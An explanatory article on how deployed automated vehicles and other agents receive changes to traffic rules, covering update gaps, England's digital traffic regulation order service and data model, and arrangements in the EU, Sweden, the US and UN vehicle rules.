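# Keeping deployed autonomous agents current when the rules they must follow change

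## What has to happen when a rule changes

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Self-driving cars, pavement delivery robots and drones are examples. So are programs that use language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, to answer questions about benefits, process claims or place orders on someone's behalf.

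When a council lowers a speed limit or a company tightens its refund policy, every deployed agent covered by the change has to receive the new rule and start following it at the right moment. Road traffic has the most developed arrangements for this. The vehicles use an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. An ADS works only within set conditions, such as certain road types, areas and weather, which engineers call its operational design domain.

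### Publication binds people who have not read it

A rule maker, the body with legal power to make or change a rule, can normally give notice through official publication without reaching every person the rule affects. Under *Filing document as constructive notice* (2023), a section of the United States Code, an agency gives sufficient notice to everyone affected by filing its rule for the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, except where a statute provides otherwise or where notice by publication is legally insufficient.

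In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp v. Merrill* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a government corporation's published regulations bound wheat growers "regardless of actual knowledge" of what was in them. The corporation had published its wheat insurance regulations on 7 February 1945. In March, some Idaho growers applied for cover on 460 acres and told the corporation's local agent that they were reseeding 400 of them on winter wheat land. The agent advised that the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it in July, and the corporation refused to pay for the reseeded acres because its regulations excluded them. The court sided with the corporation. Four justices dissented, including Justice Jackson, who wrote that a farmer who read the Federal Register closely enough to protect himself would "never get time to plant any crops".

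The case concerned a claim on public money, and the majority relied on that. But it also made the point more generally, comparing published regulations with statutes, which everyone is presumed to know.

Traffic law relaxes the principle in places. Under *Part VI Speed Limits* of Britain's Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, no court may convict a driver of breaking a limit on a road without street lighting unless signs show the limit. Human drivers rely on the signs, because hardly anyone reads the council's notices.

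A machine, by contrast, acts on a stored copy of the rules, and publishing a new rule changes the law but not the copy. Jackson's objection is somewhat weaker here, since software could read every issue of an official journal and still do its other work. But the announcement is prose, often in a local newspaper, and nothing connects it to the copy in the vehicle.

A language model's stored copy is whatever it absorbed from its training data, which contains nothing about events after a date called the knowledge cutoff. A model with a cutoff in May has no record of an amendment that a parliament passes in June. Developers work around this with retrieval, in which software fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. But the fetched documents can also be old. The British government's legislation website carries a warning that its revised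 texts may not be fully up to date, and it has *The Road Traffic (Temporary Restrictions) Procedure Regulations 1992*, which still matter for roadworks, only in the version that ministers signed in 1992.

### The steps from legal text to changed behaviour

*Intelligent transport systems* (2025), a report from the international standards body ISO, sets out a chain of steps for road rules. It belongs to a series on the management of electronic traffic regulations (METR), which covers the trustworthy distribution of rules and leaves their content to governments. The version of the chain below adds British practice and lists installation as a separate step.

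1. **The rule maker makes the rule.** For a local speed limit in England or Wales, a traffic authority makes a traffic regulation order (TRO), the legal document that sets the limit.
2. **It publishes the rule.** *The Local Authorities’ Traffic Orders (Procedure) (England and Wales) Regulations 1996* give the authority 14 days from making a permanent order to put a notice in a local newspaper. The authority must also place adequate signs before the order comes into force.
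3. **Someone turns the text into data.** The result has to be machine-readable, so that software can extract the road, the limit and the dates without interpreting prose. METR adds a digital signature, which lets a vehicle check who issued the rule.
4. **Someone distributes the data.** A distributor collects the rules for an area and passes them on, sometimes through a map maker, to the vehicles that need them.
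5. **The agent installs the data and applies it.** These are separate acts. A vehicle can hold a new limit for weeks before it starts to drive by it.
6. **Users report errors back.** A vehicle whose camera sees a 30 sign where its data has 40 can send a discrepancy report, and a handler investigates and corrects whichever is wrong.

Responsibility for the third step is the least settled. ISO/TC 204's *Management of Electronic Surface Transport Regulations (METR) Vision* (2021), an early draft from the ISO committee behind the series, observed that most countries contain thousands of jurisdictions and that each developer of automated vehicles had to digitise their rules for itself. Those rules varied. At the time of the draft, Pennsylvania let delivery robots travel at up to 12 mph and Florida up to 15; Pennsylvania accepted robots of up to 550 pounds and Washington only 120. The committee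 wanted the rule maker, or a translator working for it, to digitise the rules once for all developers.

Digitising a rule does not by itself give the data legal force. England has a national service for digital versions of traffic regulation orders (D-TROs). The government's guidance, *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025), describes a D-TRO as a digital extract of the order and "not a legal document". ISO also reports that many places are starting with electronic rules that only supplement the signs.

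The 2021 draft gave several reasons why a car with cameras needs this even though the authority has to put up signs anyway: signs fade, trees and lorries hide them, they contradict one another, and some are out of date. A car relying on cameras also detects a rule only when it reaches the sign, which is too late to plan a route around a closure. Developers therefore have good reason to use both sources, but they then need a way to decide between them when they disagree.

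Agents that don't operate in traffic need the same steps in a different form. For a language model, the third step may only require adding the amended text to the collection it retrieves from. Someone still has to notice the amendment, add it, and remove the old text.

### Publication date, effective date and adoption date

Three dates matter for any change. The publication date is when the rule maker announces the rule. The effective date is when the rule begins to bind, which may be later. The adoption date is when a given agent starts to apply it. The gap is the time during which the agent follows the old rule although the new one is already law:

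gap = adoption date − effective date

In a hypothetical example, a council lowers a road's speed limit from 40 to 30 mph. Automated vehicles make 400 trips a day on that road, using the limit stored in their maps.

| Date | Event | Days from effective date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The council makes the order | −30 |
| By 15 June | The council publishes its notice | −16 or earlier |
| 1 July | The 30 mph limit takes effect | 0 |
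| 12 July | The map maker releases the change | +11 |
| 26 July | The vehicles install and apply it | +25 |

The gap is 25 days, and 25 × 400 = 10,000 trips use the old limit.

The update took 55 days to get from order to vehicle, but the 30 days before 1 July did no harm because 40 mph was still the law. The vehicles only needed the new data by 1 July. Installation takes 14 days here, so a release on 17 June would have been just in time. Each day of delay after that means another 400 trips made with outdated data. A map maker that wants to cut the gap therefore benefits a good deal from knowing which updates have close deadlines, since speeding up an update that would have arrived early anyway makes no difference.

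Applying a rule too early is also an error. Suppose a vehicle receives the new limit in June, with no start date attached, and applies it on 20 June. For 11 days it drives at 30 where 40 is lawful, a gap of minus 11 days in the formula. If the whole fleet does the same, 4,400 trips are affected. In this case the early change probably does no harm beyond annoying the traffic behind. But if the limit were rising from 30 to 40, the early vehicle would be speeding. "Apply it as soon as it arrives" is a poor policy for that reason, and so is "wait until everyone has it". The data has to include the start date, and the vehicle has to keep the old limit until then.

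Reading signs with a camera can lead to the same mistake. The council must put up its signs before the order comes into force, so unless it covers them, a 30 sign may be visible while the limit is still 40.

Each agent has its own gap, and the agents in a fleet rarely all update at once. If half the vehicles in the example install the change on 26 July and the other half on 9 August, the later half has a gap of 39 days, and the total rises to 200 × 25 + 200 × 39 = 12,800 trips. A language model without retrieval may have no adoption date until its developer trains a new version.

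The publication date is not in the formula, but it determines how much time everyone has to prepare. The English and Welsh regulations guarantee very little time. No part of an order may come into force before the date on which the authority intends to publish its notice, but the authority may start the rule that same day. The council in the example allowed a month, which was more than it had to. If it had made and started the order on the same day, a 55-day chain would have produced a 55-day gap and 22,000 trips at the wrong limit.

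### Planned changes, short-notice changes and emergency orders

How the data should travel depends on how much warning a change gives and how long it lasts. A chain that suits a change to the speed limit would fail badly for a burst water main.

**Planned and lasting changes** give the most warning. Before making a permanent order, an authority must publish its proposals and allow time for objections, and it has up to two years from that first notice to make the order. A map maker can often see a change coming months ahead, but a proposal may fail, so nobody should load it as a rule. ISO expects users to pull nearly all lasting rules, fetching them in bulk from a central source well before they need them. The vehicle can store each rule with its start date.

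**Temporary changes at short notice** are mostly for roadworks. The *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984* lets a traffic authority make an order restricting or closing a road for works, or because of likely danger to the public. The 1992 regulations require the authority to give at least seven days' notice in a newspaper before making the order. Part II of the Act, *Traffic Regulation in Special Cases*, normally limits the order to 18 months, or six months on a footpath, and many closures will be far shorter.

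If a six-week closure starts on the day the authority makes the order, and the update takes the full 55 days to pass through the chain, the closure ends 13 days before the vehicles receive the update. They drive up to the barriers for six weeks and then, if the data has no end date, avoid a road that has reopened. Waiting for the next map release does not work for rules this short-lived. The vehicles, or the company that runs them, have to check for changes every day or so, and they need the end date as much as the start date.

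**Immediate orders in an emergency** allow no preparation. When a restriction must start "without delay", the 1984 Act lets the authority impose it by a simple notice. The notice lapses after five days if the reason is works and after 21 days if it is danger. By the day it issues the notice, the authority must inform the police, the fire service and any other road authority whose traffic the restriction affects. It must also put up signs, but it does not have to inform map makers or vehicle operators.

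Pulling does not work here because a vehicle that downloaded its rules this morning and treats them as valid until tonight has no reason to ask again. ISO concludes that a rule that starts while users still consider their stored copies current has to be pushed, or sent without a request, often from a transmitter near where the rule applies. The alternative is for vehicles to keep requesting the rules. ISO/TC 204's *24315-1 METR ConOps*, a 2022 draft, estimated that a driving system needs an accurate picture of the rules every tenth of a second, and said that downloading all of them that often would be very inefficient because most rarely change.

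California has built its own push channel. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces that local emergency officials may send electronic geofencing directives, which mark out an area on a map, to clear driverless vehicles from an emergency zone. According to the Miami Herald, manufacturers must direct their fleets to leave the area within two minutes. The order goes straight to the company running the fleet because no map maker could issue an update that quickly. The emergency-response provisions take effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

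Some emergency rules cannot be converted into data, such as those a police officer makes up on the spot while waving cars through a junction. For these cases, the 2022 draft proposed a message that tells vehicles only that someone is overriding the usual rules at that place. Each ADS can then work out whether the road is still within its operational design domain. Authorities can write evacuation plans in advance, however, so the draft would have vehicles download each plan as an ordinary, inactive rule. A short signal would then activate it during an evacuation.

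## Who must tell the machines

A new speed limit can reach an automated vehicle in three ways. The council can publish it as data, the company behind the vehicle can look for it, or an intermediary such as a map maker can collect rules from councils and pass them on. Lawmakers can put the duty on any of these bodies, and most of the places described below use a mixture.

### The case for each arrangement

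The main reason to make the rule maker publish the data is that it knows about the rule before anyone else does. The council that lowered its limit from 40 to 30 mph knew on 1 June which stretch of road the change covered and when it would start, but everyone else had to work that out from a prose notice.

Publishing once also takes less work overall. England has roughly 160 highway authorities. If ten developers of automated vehicles each collected orders from all of them, they would need about 1,600 separate arrangements, and each would have to enter the same speed limits separately. If every authority sends its rules to one national service and every developer reads from it, about 170 connections are enough.

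The council produces the data file, but other people get most of the benefit. Its speed limit is valid whether or not a robotaxi can read it, so a busy traffic office has little reason to prioritize the file over the next traffic order.

The developer has a much better reason to care, at least if it can lose its licence when its vehicles break the law. It is also the only party that can change how the vehicle drives. A council that has sent a correct file has done its part, but the developer still has to install the rule and make sure the vehicle follows it. The developer must therefore bear some of the responsibility, whatever else the law provides.

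But a developer can only follow a rule it can find. The Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, which documents the data model for England's national service, reports that a government review of local transport data found in 2018 that data about traffic regulation orders (TROs) was slow to access and clean, and that there was no central place to look. Private companies were "being forced to collect TRO data manually". A large developer can pay people to do this, but a small one may not be able to, and neither can read an order that is kept in a filing cabinet.

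An intermediary spares both sides most of that effort. It can also compare sources and notice when two neighbouring authorities give different limits for the same road. However, a map maker cannot make a council send anything, and a commercial one will probably prioritise the roads its customers use. Using an intermediary also adds a step. In the speed limit example, 11 days of the 25-day gap had passed before the map maker released the change.

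England is introducing both publishing duties and manufacturers' duties, which work better together because each covers a step that the other party can't perform.

### England has a power to require data but no duty yet

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the legal regime for self-driving vehicles, and section 93 covers how they get traffic rules. It allows the Secretary of State to make regulations requiring a "traffic regulation authority" in England to provide "prescribed information about a relevant traffic regulation measure". The Welsh Ministers have the same power for Wales. The section has no equivalent for Scotland, though the Act also provides for self-driving vehicles there.

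A traffic regulation authority is anyone with the power to make the orders and notices listed in section 93, which mostly means councils. The list covers permanent orders, London's orders, experimental orders, temporary orders and notices, special event closures, and speed limits. Temporary notices include emergency ones, which authorities do not yet have to report to map makers, though regulations under section 93 could require them to.

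Section 93's list does not include section 17 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, under which ministers set variable speed limits on motorways, or Acts of Parliament that change a driving rule for the whole country. Even with all the information that could be provided under section 93, a developer would still have to find out about those changes by other means.

Within the list, ministers have considerable freedom. The regulations must specify who receives the information, when the authority has to send it, and in what "manner and form". They can cover orders that authorities made before the Act existed, and can require an authority to report other bodies' measures that have effect in its area. The only real condition is that the minister must think the data will help authorised automated vehicles, or electronic equipment that drives other vehicles or helps people drive them. A satnav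 seems to qualify, so the case for a data duty does not depend on how many self-driving cars come into use.

The power to apply the regulations to existing orders could matter more than it appears to. A vehicle needs the limits that have not changed for twenty years as well as updates on those that have. If the regulations cover only new orders, developers will still have to collect the old ones themselves or rely on a map maker that has.

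Ministers can also require authorities to follow a data standard "as it exists from time to time". The department could then revise the format without making new regulations, which is sensible because data models change often. But the department warns in its documentation that the model may change without notification, so a council could fall out of compliance without having done anything differently.

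Section 93 came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* (2026). This activated the power to make regulations, but it did not require any council to send data, because only the regulations can impose that duty.

The previous government consulted on the idea behind those regulations in 2022. The plan, recorded in the Department for Transport's *Traffic regulation orders*, was to amend the 1984 Act to require authorities to share all the data from their orders with a single government platform. More than 87% of respondents supported the proposal, according to *Consultation on draft regulations for digital traffic orders* (2025), a notice from HAUC(UK), which brings together highway authorities and utilities. The department consulted on draft regulations from 23 January to 21 March 2025. The draft set out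 what information authorities would have to send and when.

By that summer the industry was impatient. Highways News' *UK transport and tech leaders urge government to set crucial deadline* reported on a coalition that wanted a firm date. Dan Hubert, the chief executive of AppyWay, complained that the expected start had moved from July 2025 to October and was "drifting toward 2026". Robotaxis already carry passengers in American cities that have no national machine-readable source, using cameras and maps that their developers maintain at their own expense. The coalition therefore overstated its case when it argued that automated vehicles could not interpret and obey the rules of the road without one. There is still a good argument for a public source, because it would make the developers' work cheaper and probably more reliable.

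Ministers had still not made the regulations at the end of September 2026. AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* (2026), last updated on 29 September, described them as the remaining step, expected before Parliament "soon". It said councils would then have roughly 12 weeks to start producing new orders in the digital format.

AppyWay sells traffic order software to councils, so it benefits if they think the change is urgent. It tells them that the Act "already" makes digital data a legal requirement, but section 93 only provides that ministers "may" impose one. It also expects a vote in Parliament, but under section 97 these regulations follow the negative procedure, which means they can become law without a vote unless one of the Houses decides to reject them. Lack of parliamentary time is therefore a weaker excuse for delay than councils might think.

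The government is covering part of the cost. AppyWay reports that on 24 September the department confirmed a one-year payment of £37,000 to every highway authority in England, regardless of size, for a total of about £5.9 million. That may be generous for a small authority that makes few orders and already has suitable software, but too little for a large county with decades of paper orders. Councils will have to fund later years themselves unless digital orders save them money. AppyWay advertises a 50% saving in the time Cambridgeshire County Council spends producing orders. The company chose which success stories to publish, but even half that saving would give councils a reason of their own to take part.

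The consequences for a council that ignores the duty are also unsettled. Section 93 itself contains no penalty. AppyWay tells councils to expect some mix of fines, warnings or formal action, and says the details are still being worked out.

The department does not expect authorities to create or first publish their orders through the national service, so even a fully compliant council will still make each order in the usual way. Anyone can read the resulting D-TROs for free, but if a D-TRO gives a speed limit of 40 mph where the order sets 30 mph, the legal limit is 30 mph.

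### What British law will expect of the developer

The Act addresses the developer's side through its test for authorising self-driving vehicles. The Secretary of State can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without anyone watching over it. Travelling legally means with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. The Secretary of State must impose requirements designed to give that company "general responsibility" for ensuring that the vehicle "continues to satisfy" the test. A car that drove lawfully in June may fail the test in July, with no fault in its software, because a council has changed a speed limit and the car still has the old one.

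It is unclear how much of this the law allows, because the Act sets no numerical threshold for an acceptably low risk. In the speed limit example, vehicles made 10,000 trips with the wrong limit. Suppose the same fleet made two million trips nationwide in those 25 days. The affected trips would be 0.5% of the fleet's total, but 100% of its trips on that road. The Act requires officials to assess a vehicle by reference to the location and circumstances of its travel, so a regulator could reasonably use the figure for the single road, although a developer would prefer the national one.

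The Secretary of State will be able to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement after a single traffic infraction, or if the vehicle no longer passes the test in all the places and conditions that its authorisation covers. If the minister only suspects one of these problems, they can suspend or temporarily vary the authorisation while investigating. Varying it will often be the proportionate response to a missed rule, since the minister could remove one town from the authorisation until the company has corrected its map and leave the fleet running elsewhere.

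None of these provisions makes the company's responsibility depend on whether the council sent its data. A developer that never received a new limit would surely say so in its defence, and a sensible regulator would listen. But the regulator could still act on the infraction. This gives developers a reason to keep their cameras and survey cars even after the national service is complete.

The department has also considered the problem of changing traffic rules in connection with type approval, in which officials check a vehicle design against technical standards before it goes on sale. The Act lets ministers amend those standards for automated vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) say the amendments could include obligations that continue after approval, and give "changes in traffic rules" as an example of why these might be needed.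 The notes only explain the Act, so they indicate what ministers may do but are not binding.

Most of this, including the continuing duty on self-driving entities, is not yet in force. In its briefing *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), the law firm Jones Day expects the Act to come fully into force from late 2027. The government brought the part on passenger permits into force early, also on 15 May 2026, so that companies could run commercial pilots.

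The permits offer a partial substitute. Before granting one, the national authority must consult any traffic authorities and emergency services that it thinks the proposed service will substantially affect, so the councils concerned will know which company is coming. It can also attach conditions about collecting and sharing information. These could require an operator to report how it keeps its road rules current, or to name someone councils can ring about a closure. For a pilot in one city, this might work better than a national database because a handful of people can talk to each other, but it would not scale to 160 authorities.

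### The European Union requires states to make road data available

EU law makes governments responsible for publishing road data. Directive (EU) 2023/2661 amended the Union's older directive on intelligent transport systems, and member states had until 21 December 2025 to write the changes into national law. They must ensure that certain road data exist in digital form and are accessible to others. These data include traffic rules, such as speed limits and access restrictions, and information about roadworks and closures. The deadlines depend on the type of data and the class of road, and are generally earlier for the main European routes than for local streets.

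Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/670, which has applied since 1 January 2025, requires road authorities and operators that hold the relevant data to make it available through a national access point, an online portal for a country's transport data. They must use standard formats, including TN-ITS for changes in road attributes.

The delegated regulation alone leaves a large gap because it covers only data that already exists in machine-readable form. A town that holds a rule only on paper does not have to digitise or share it. The amended directive closes much of this gap for the data on its list by requiring states to make sure that the data exists.

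The arrangement still connects developers only indirectly to the body that makes the rule. The duty rests on the state, which has to get its municipalities to cooperate by whatever means its constitution allows. If they don't, the European Commission can take the state to court, but that takes years and won't help a car already approaching a wrongly mapped street. These laws also concern only the supply of information, so national law, rather than the database, still determines the legal speed limit.

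### Sweden makes electronic publication part of making the rule

Under a 2007 ordinance, authorities in Sweden publish their local traffic rules in a national electronic collection run by the Swedish Transport Agency. A rule generally cannot take effect until it is published there.

This largely solves the problem of incentives. An English council can put up signs and enforce a new parking ban without sending a file to the national service, but a Swedish council must publish its ban electronically before it can fine anyone under it. The Swedish council will therefore publish for its own purposes, without a grant or the threat of a penalty, and developers benefit as a side effect.

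But a requirement like this makes clerical mistakes more serious. If an official forgets to publish a lower limit outside a school, the limit may not bind anyone, including human drivers who can see the sign. England's approach is more forgiving because a missing file doesn't change the law and affects only those who rely on the data.

Electronic publication also doesn't necessarily make a rule machine-readable. The binding rule is still a text, so somebody has to derive the structured data from it or record the data alongside it, and a map maker's version is only a copy. But the developer knows where to look and can be fairly sure that the collection is complete, which was not the case in England according to the 2018 review.

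### The United States leaves most of the work to developers

American traffic law comes mainly from states and cities, and no federal law requires them to publish it as data. The federal Department of Transportation has supported a voluntary specification, the Work Zone Data Exchange, which gives road agencies a common format for describing roadworks in feeds that any developer can read. Places with money and technical staff are more likely to adopt a voluntary standard. The specification concentrates on roadworks, so it does not give developers a city's ordinary speed limits and turn bans.

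States leave it to developers to keep up with traffic law. Texas, for instance, requires an automated vehicle to be capable of complying with the state's traffic laws, so the developer has to find out what those laws are and notice when they change. Companies have coped partly by operating in a limited number of cities, where they can survey the streets themselves and get to know the local officials. This becomes harder with each city they add, and a company that sells cars to private owners can't choose where they are driven in the same way.

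California's emergency geofencing directives are an exception, but they do not cover the everyday stock of traffic rules.

### International vehicle rules require compliance with local law

Developers that sell in many countries also have to satisfy international rules on vehicle design. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (Global Issues, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to test their systems rigorously, monitor them continuously, record data and submit their safety management to audits.

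Continuous monitoring is most relevant to changing rules because it keeps the manufacturer responsible after the sale. However, it may not reveal a missed change. A car that drives at 39 under an outdated speed limit of 40 looks normal in its own records. The manufacturer will find the error only if it compares those records with another source, such as the signs that the car's camera detected or a current copy of the official data.

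An earlier and narrower UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, also requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is operating. The EU has a similar requirement in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, under which authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

A duty to comply with a country's traffic rules is presumably a duty to comply with them as they stand on the day. It therefore implies that the manufacturer must keep up with changes, though it does not supply the means of doing so. The official who approves a design can check how the system responds to a speed limit and whether the company has a process for updating its rules. The official can't check the limits that thousands of municipalities will set over the next ten years. For those, the manufacturer depends on the arrangements in each place where its vehicles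 drive:

| Place | Who publishes the rules as data | Is it compulsory? | Do the data have legal force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Traffic authorities, through the national D-TRO service | Not as of late September 2026; ministers have the power to require it | No, the order remains the law |
| European Union | Road authorities and operators, through national access points | Yes for listed data, with deadlines that vary by type of data and class of road | EU law gives them none; national law decides |
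| Sweden | The authority that makes the rule, in the national electronic collection | Yes | The published rule does, and generally cannot take effect without publication; copies of it do not |
| United States | State and local agencies that choose to | Not under federal law | No |

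## Publishing a traffic order as data

The 2018 review that found companies collecting English traffic orders by hand also found that councils' orders followed no standard format that software could read. The Department for Transport calls the process of amending an order "labour intensive, time consuming, and costly". A single order may cover parking on hundreds of streets, so an official who wants to move one bay first has to find it in the text.

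The department responded with a data model, a fixed list of fields and permitted values that every council would use to describe its orders. It tried the model with eight local authorities in 2019 and 2020 and tested it on real orders from four authorities in 2021 and 2022. The Department for Transport's *Releases* page dates version 4.0.0 to 31 March 2026.

### What a digital record contains

Each D-TRO covers one order. The Department for Transport's *A Tour of the Data Model* divides its contents into what the rule is, where it applies, when, and to whom, plus the price if there is a charge.

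The outermost part, called the source, identifies the order and the council that made it. The source contains one or more provisions. A provision is one type of rule with one set of conditions, though it can apply in several places. An order that lowers a speed limit, adds a bus lane and changes the parking on the same street needs at least three provisions.

Every provision has a regulation that specifies the type of rule. A speed limit can be a number or a reference to a national limit, such as the one for dual carriageways. Most other rules come from a list of about 75 types, such as banned U-turns and taxi ranks, and roughly 30 of them concern the kerb. If nothing on the list fits, the council can name its own type and paste in the wording of the order.

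Suppose the road whose limit falls from 40 to 30 mph is called Mill Road, and the council makes a new order for it. These are the main fields of a simplified record:

| Part | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Source | `troName` | Mill Road (30 mph Speed Limit) Order 2026 |
| Source | `reference` | MILL-2026 |
| Source | `actionType` | `new` |
| Source | `traCreator` | the council's code number |
| Source | `madeDate` | 2026-06-01 |
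| Source | `comingIntoForceDate` | 2026-07-01 |
| Provision | `reference` | MILL-2026-01 |
| Provision | `actionType` | `new` |
| Provision | `orderReportingPoint` | `permanentNoticeOfMaking` |
| Provision | `provisionDescription` | 30 mph limit, Station Road to the river bridge |
| Regulation | `speedLimitValueBased` | `maximumSpeedLimit`, 30 mph |
| Regulation | `timeZone` | `Europe/London` |
| Regulated place | `linestring` | LINESTRING(451200 318400, 451950 318620) |
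| Regulated place | `direction` | `bidirectional` |
| Regulated place | `usrn` | the street's number in the national gazetteer |
| Condition | `timeValidity`, `start` | 2026-07-01T00:00:00 |

The coordinates are metres on the British National Grid, so this limit covers a straight stretch of about 780 metres. The limit is permanent, so it has no end date. A full record needs more than this, including whether the road is on a bus route.

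The force date and the start time coincide here, but for roadworks they often differ. In the department's example, a temporary order is valid for 18 months from 1 January 2024, but the council plans to use it only from 1 to 3 April. The record has the 18 months as its outer limits and the three days as a "valid period" inside them. Software that reads only the outer dates will route traffic away from the road for the full 18 months, even when it is open.

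Some maintenance orders have no planned dates when the council makes them. The council marks the record for such an order as a placeholder, sets its start to midnight on 1 January 1970, and sends an update when it knows the dates. A program that ignores the placeholder mark will treat the road as closed since 1970.

### Conditions and exemptions

A speed limit usually applies to everyone all day, but a loading ban rarely does. Here is the regulation for a ban on loading from 8 to 10 on weekday mornings, with an exemption for pedal cycles so that cargo bikes can still deliver:

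```json
"regulation": {
  "isDynamic": false,
  "timeZone": "Europe/London",
  "generalRegulation": { "regulationType": "kerbsideNoLoading" },
  "conditionSet": {
    "operator": "and",
    "conditions": [
      { "timeValidity": {
          "start": "2026-07-01T00:00:00",
          "validPeriod": [ {
            "recurringTimePeriodOfDay": [
              { "startTimeOfPeriod": "08:00:00",
                "endTimeOfPeriod": "10:00:00" } ],
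            "recurringDayWeekMonthPeriod": [
              { "applicableDay": ["monday", "tuesday",
                "wednesday", "thursday", "friday"] } ]
          } ] } },
      { "negate": true,
        "vehicleCharacteristics": { "vehicleType": "pedalCycle" } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The ban applies when the time is within the period and the vehicle is not a pedal cycle. The line `"negate": true` creates the exemption by turning "pedal cycles" into "everything except pedal cycles".

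A second exemption is easy to encode incorrectly. If the council also wants to exempt taxis, the ban should apply to vehicles that are not pedal cycles *and* not taxis. Someone who reads the order's phrase "except pedal cycles or taxis" might join the two negated conditions with "or". The record would still have a valid structure, but it would ban every vehicle, even taxis, because they are not pedal cycles, and pedal cycles, because they are not taxis.

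Exemptions that have their own exceptions are harder to encode. For example, an order might prohibit motor vehicles except for access, but add that goods vehicles over 7.5 tonnes may not use the exception. The ban then applies to a motor vehicle if it is not there for access *or* if it is a goods vehicle over 7.5 tonnes. A delivery van may enter, but an 18-tonne lorry making the same delivery may not. If the rule were encoded with "and" instead of "or", the ban would apply only to heavy lorries passing through, and any car could use the street as a short cut.

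Version 4.0.0 makes these structures less ambiguous by giving each "and" or "or" its own explicit list of conditions. Earlier versions let a council place single conditions and groups of conditions side by side without making clear how they combined, and the department acknowledges that this caused inconsistent results.

Even with better syntax, the meaning of an order's terms can be unclear. The format has a code for "access only", but the code doesn't specify whether dropping off a robotaxi passenger next door to the restricted street counts as access. That depends on the order's definitions, and perhaps on how a court has interpreted them.

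### Creating, amending and revoking a record

Councils and their software suppliers must first publish test records in a separate trial environment, according to the Department for Transport's *Register for the D-TRO Service*. Their software then sends each live record to the service through its API, a set of web addresses that programs use to exchange data. If the record passes the checks, the service returns a unique identifier.

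The Department for Transport's *What is a ‘Full’ D-TRO Record?* describes two kinds of check. Schema validation confirms that the compulsory fields are present and have the right type of content. Semantic validation checks for mistakes such as an end date before the start date, or a council code that does not belong to the sender. The department also lists accuracy among its rules, but a program with only the record cannot check whether the speed limit matches the sealed order. The council is responsible for making sure it does.

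A sample record in the Department for Transport's *Quickstart* guide shows how errors can get through. The record is a mock-up, written for an earlier version of the model and based on an order for Market Street in Draycott, Derbyshire. Its description is "No Waiting Monday to Saturday, 8am to 6pm", but its code is `kerbsideLimitedWaiting`, which would normally mean that drivers may park for a limited time. The model has a separate code for no waiting. The line marking the location also starts and ends at the same point, so the restriction has no length. A busy council could make the same mistakes in a live record.

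To amend an order, the council sends a complete new version under the same identifier, and the service marks the old version as no longer current. A label on each provision, such as `partialAmendment` or `fullRevoke`, shows what has happened to it. To revoke a whole order, the council labels the source and every provision `fullRevoke`. If it is revoking only some provisions, it labels the source as an amendment and revokes those provisions individually.

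Amending a record before a new limit takes effect can remove the old limit from the current version too early. Suppose the Mill Road limit of 40 already has a record, and on 15 June the council amends it to give 30 from 1 July. The current version then contains no limit for the second half of June, although 40 is still the law. The old version stays visible for a while, but a developer that keeps only current versions will lose the limit of 40 two weeks early.

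If the council makes a separate order instead, as in the table, it needs to submit both the new record and an update to the old one that revokes the limit of 40. The service links versions only through the record's identifier, so sending the new record doesn't change the old one. If the council forgets the update, two speed limits stay current on one road. A validation rule against contradictory overlaps might catch this, but the council is responsible for keeping its data consistent, according to the guide to the model.

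Developers should handle the label `errorFix` differently from an amendment. After an amendment, the vehicle has to wait for the new rule's start date. An error fix usually means that the rule was in force all along and the record was wrong, so the vehicle should apply the correction as soon as it can.

Resending a whole order to change one provision also risks altering something else by accident. The Department for Transport's *Provision-Level Management* sets out operations for adding, changing or deleting a single provision. These should help most with large consolidated orders, which combine a council's rules for many streets.

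### How a user fetches changes

To get the data, a company registers and waits for the Department for Transport to approve its account. It can then download everything in one file, which the department's *Preparing D-TRO data for analysis* recommends as a starting point. After that, it can request the changes.

The Department for Transport's API reference includes an events query for records that councils have created, updated or deleted between two dates. A developer's software might run it every night, fetch each changed record by its identifier, and compare the new version with the stored copy.

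A search for speed limits returns nothing, because the search filter covers the general list of rule types, which doesn't include them. The department advises users to look through the records themselves for either of the two speed limit objects. This takes a few lines of code, but a developer who doesn't know to do it could take the empty result to mean that no limits had changed.

For Mill Road, the service could remove the gap. If the council sends its record on 15 June, a nightly query picks it up by 16 June, and installation, which takes 14 days, ends on 30 June, one day before the limit changes. If the council waits until 1 July, the same process ends on 16 July, leaving a gap of 15 days, or 6,000 trips at 400 a day. The deadline ministers set for councils will therefore matter as much as the format.

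Users also have to keep up with changes to the format. The Department for Transport issued six releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The 18 November release raised the minimum number of entries in a list of conditions from one to two, and a correction nine days later put it back to one. Version 4.0.0 broke existing software. The department's *Upversioning* describes how the service converts older records to new versions of the format. Each record has separate timestamps for the council's last update and the last conversion, so users should be able to tell a change in the rule from a change in the formatting.

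### Where prose resists encoding

An order might begin a parking restriction "15 metres north of the junction with Station Road". One reader could measure from the kerb line and another from the middle of the junction. The written order can stay ambiguous until a driver contests a ticket, but the person encoding it must choose a coordinate straight away. The record is therefore more precise than the order, because it includes the encoder's own judgement about where to measure from.

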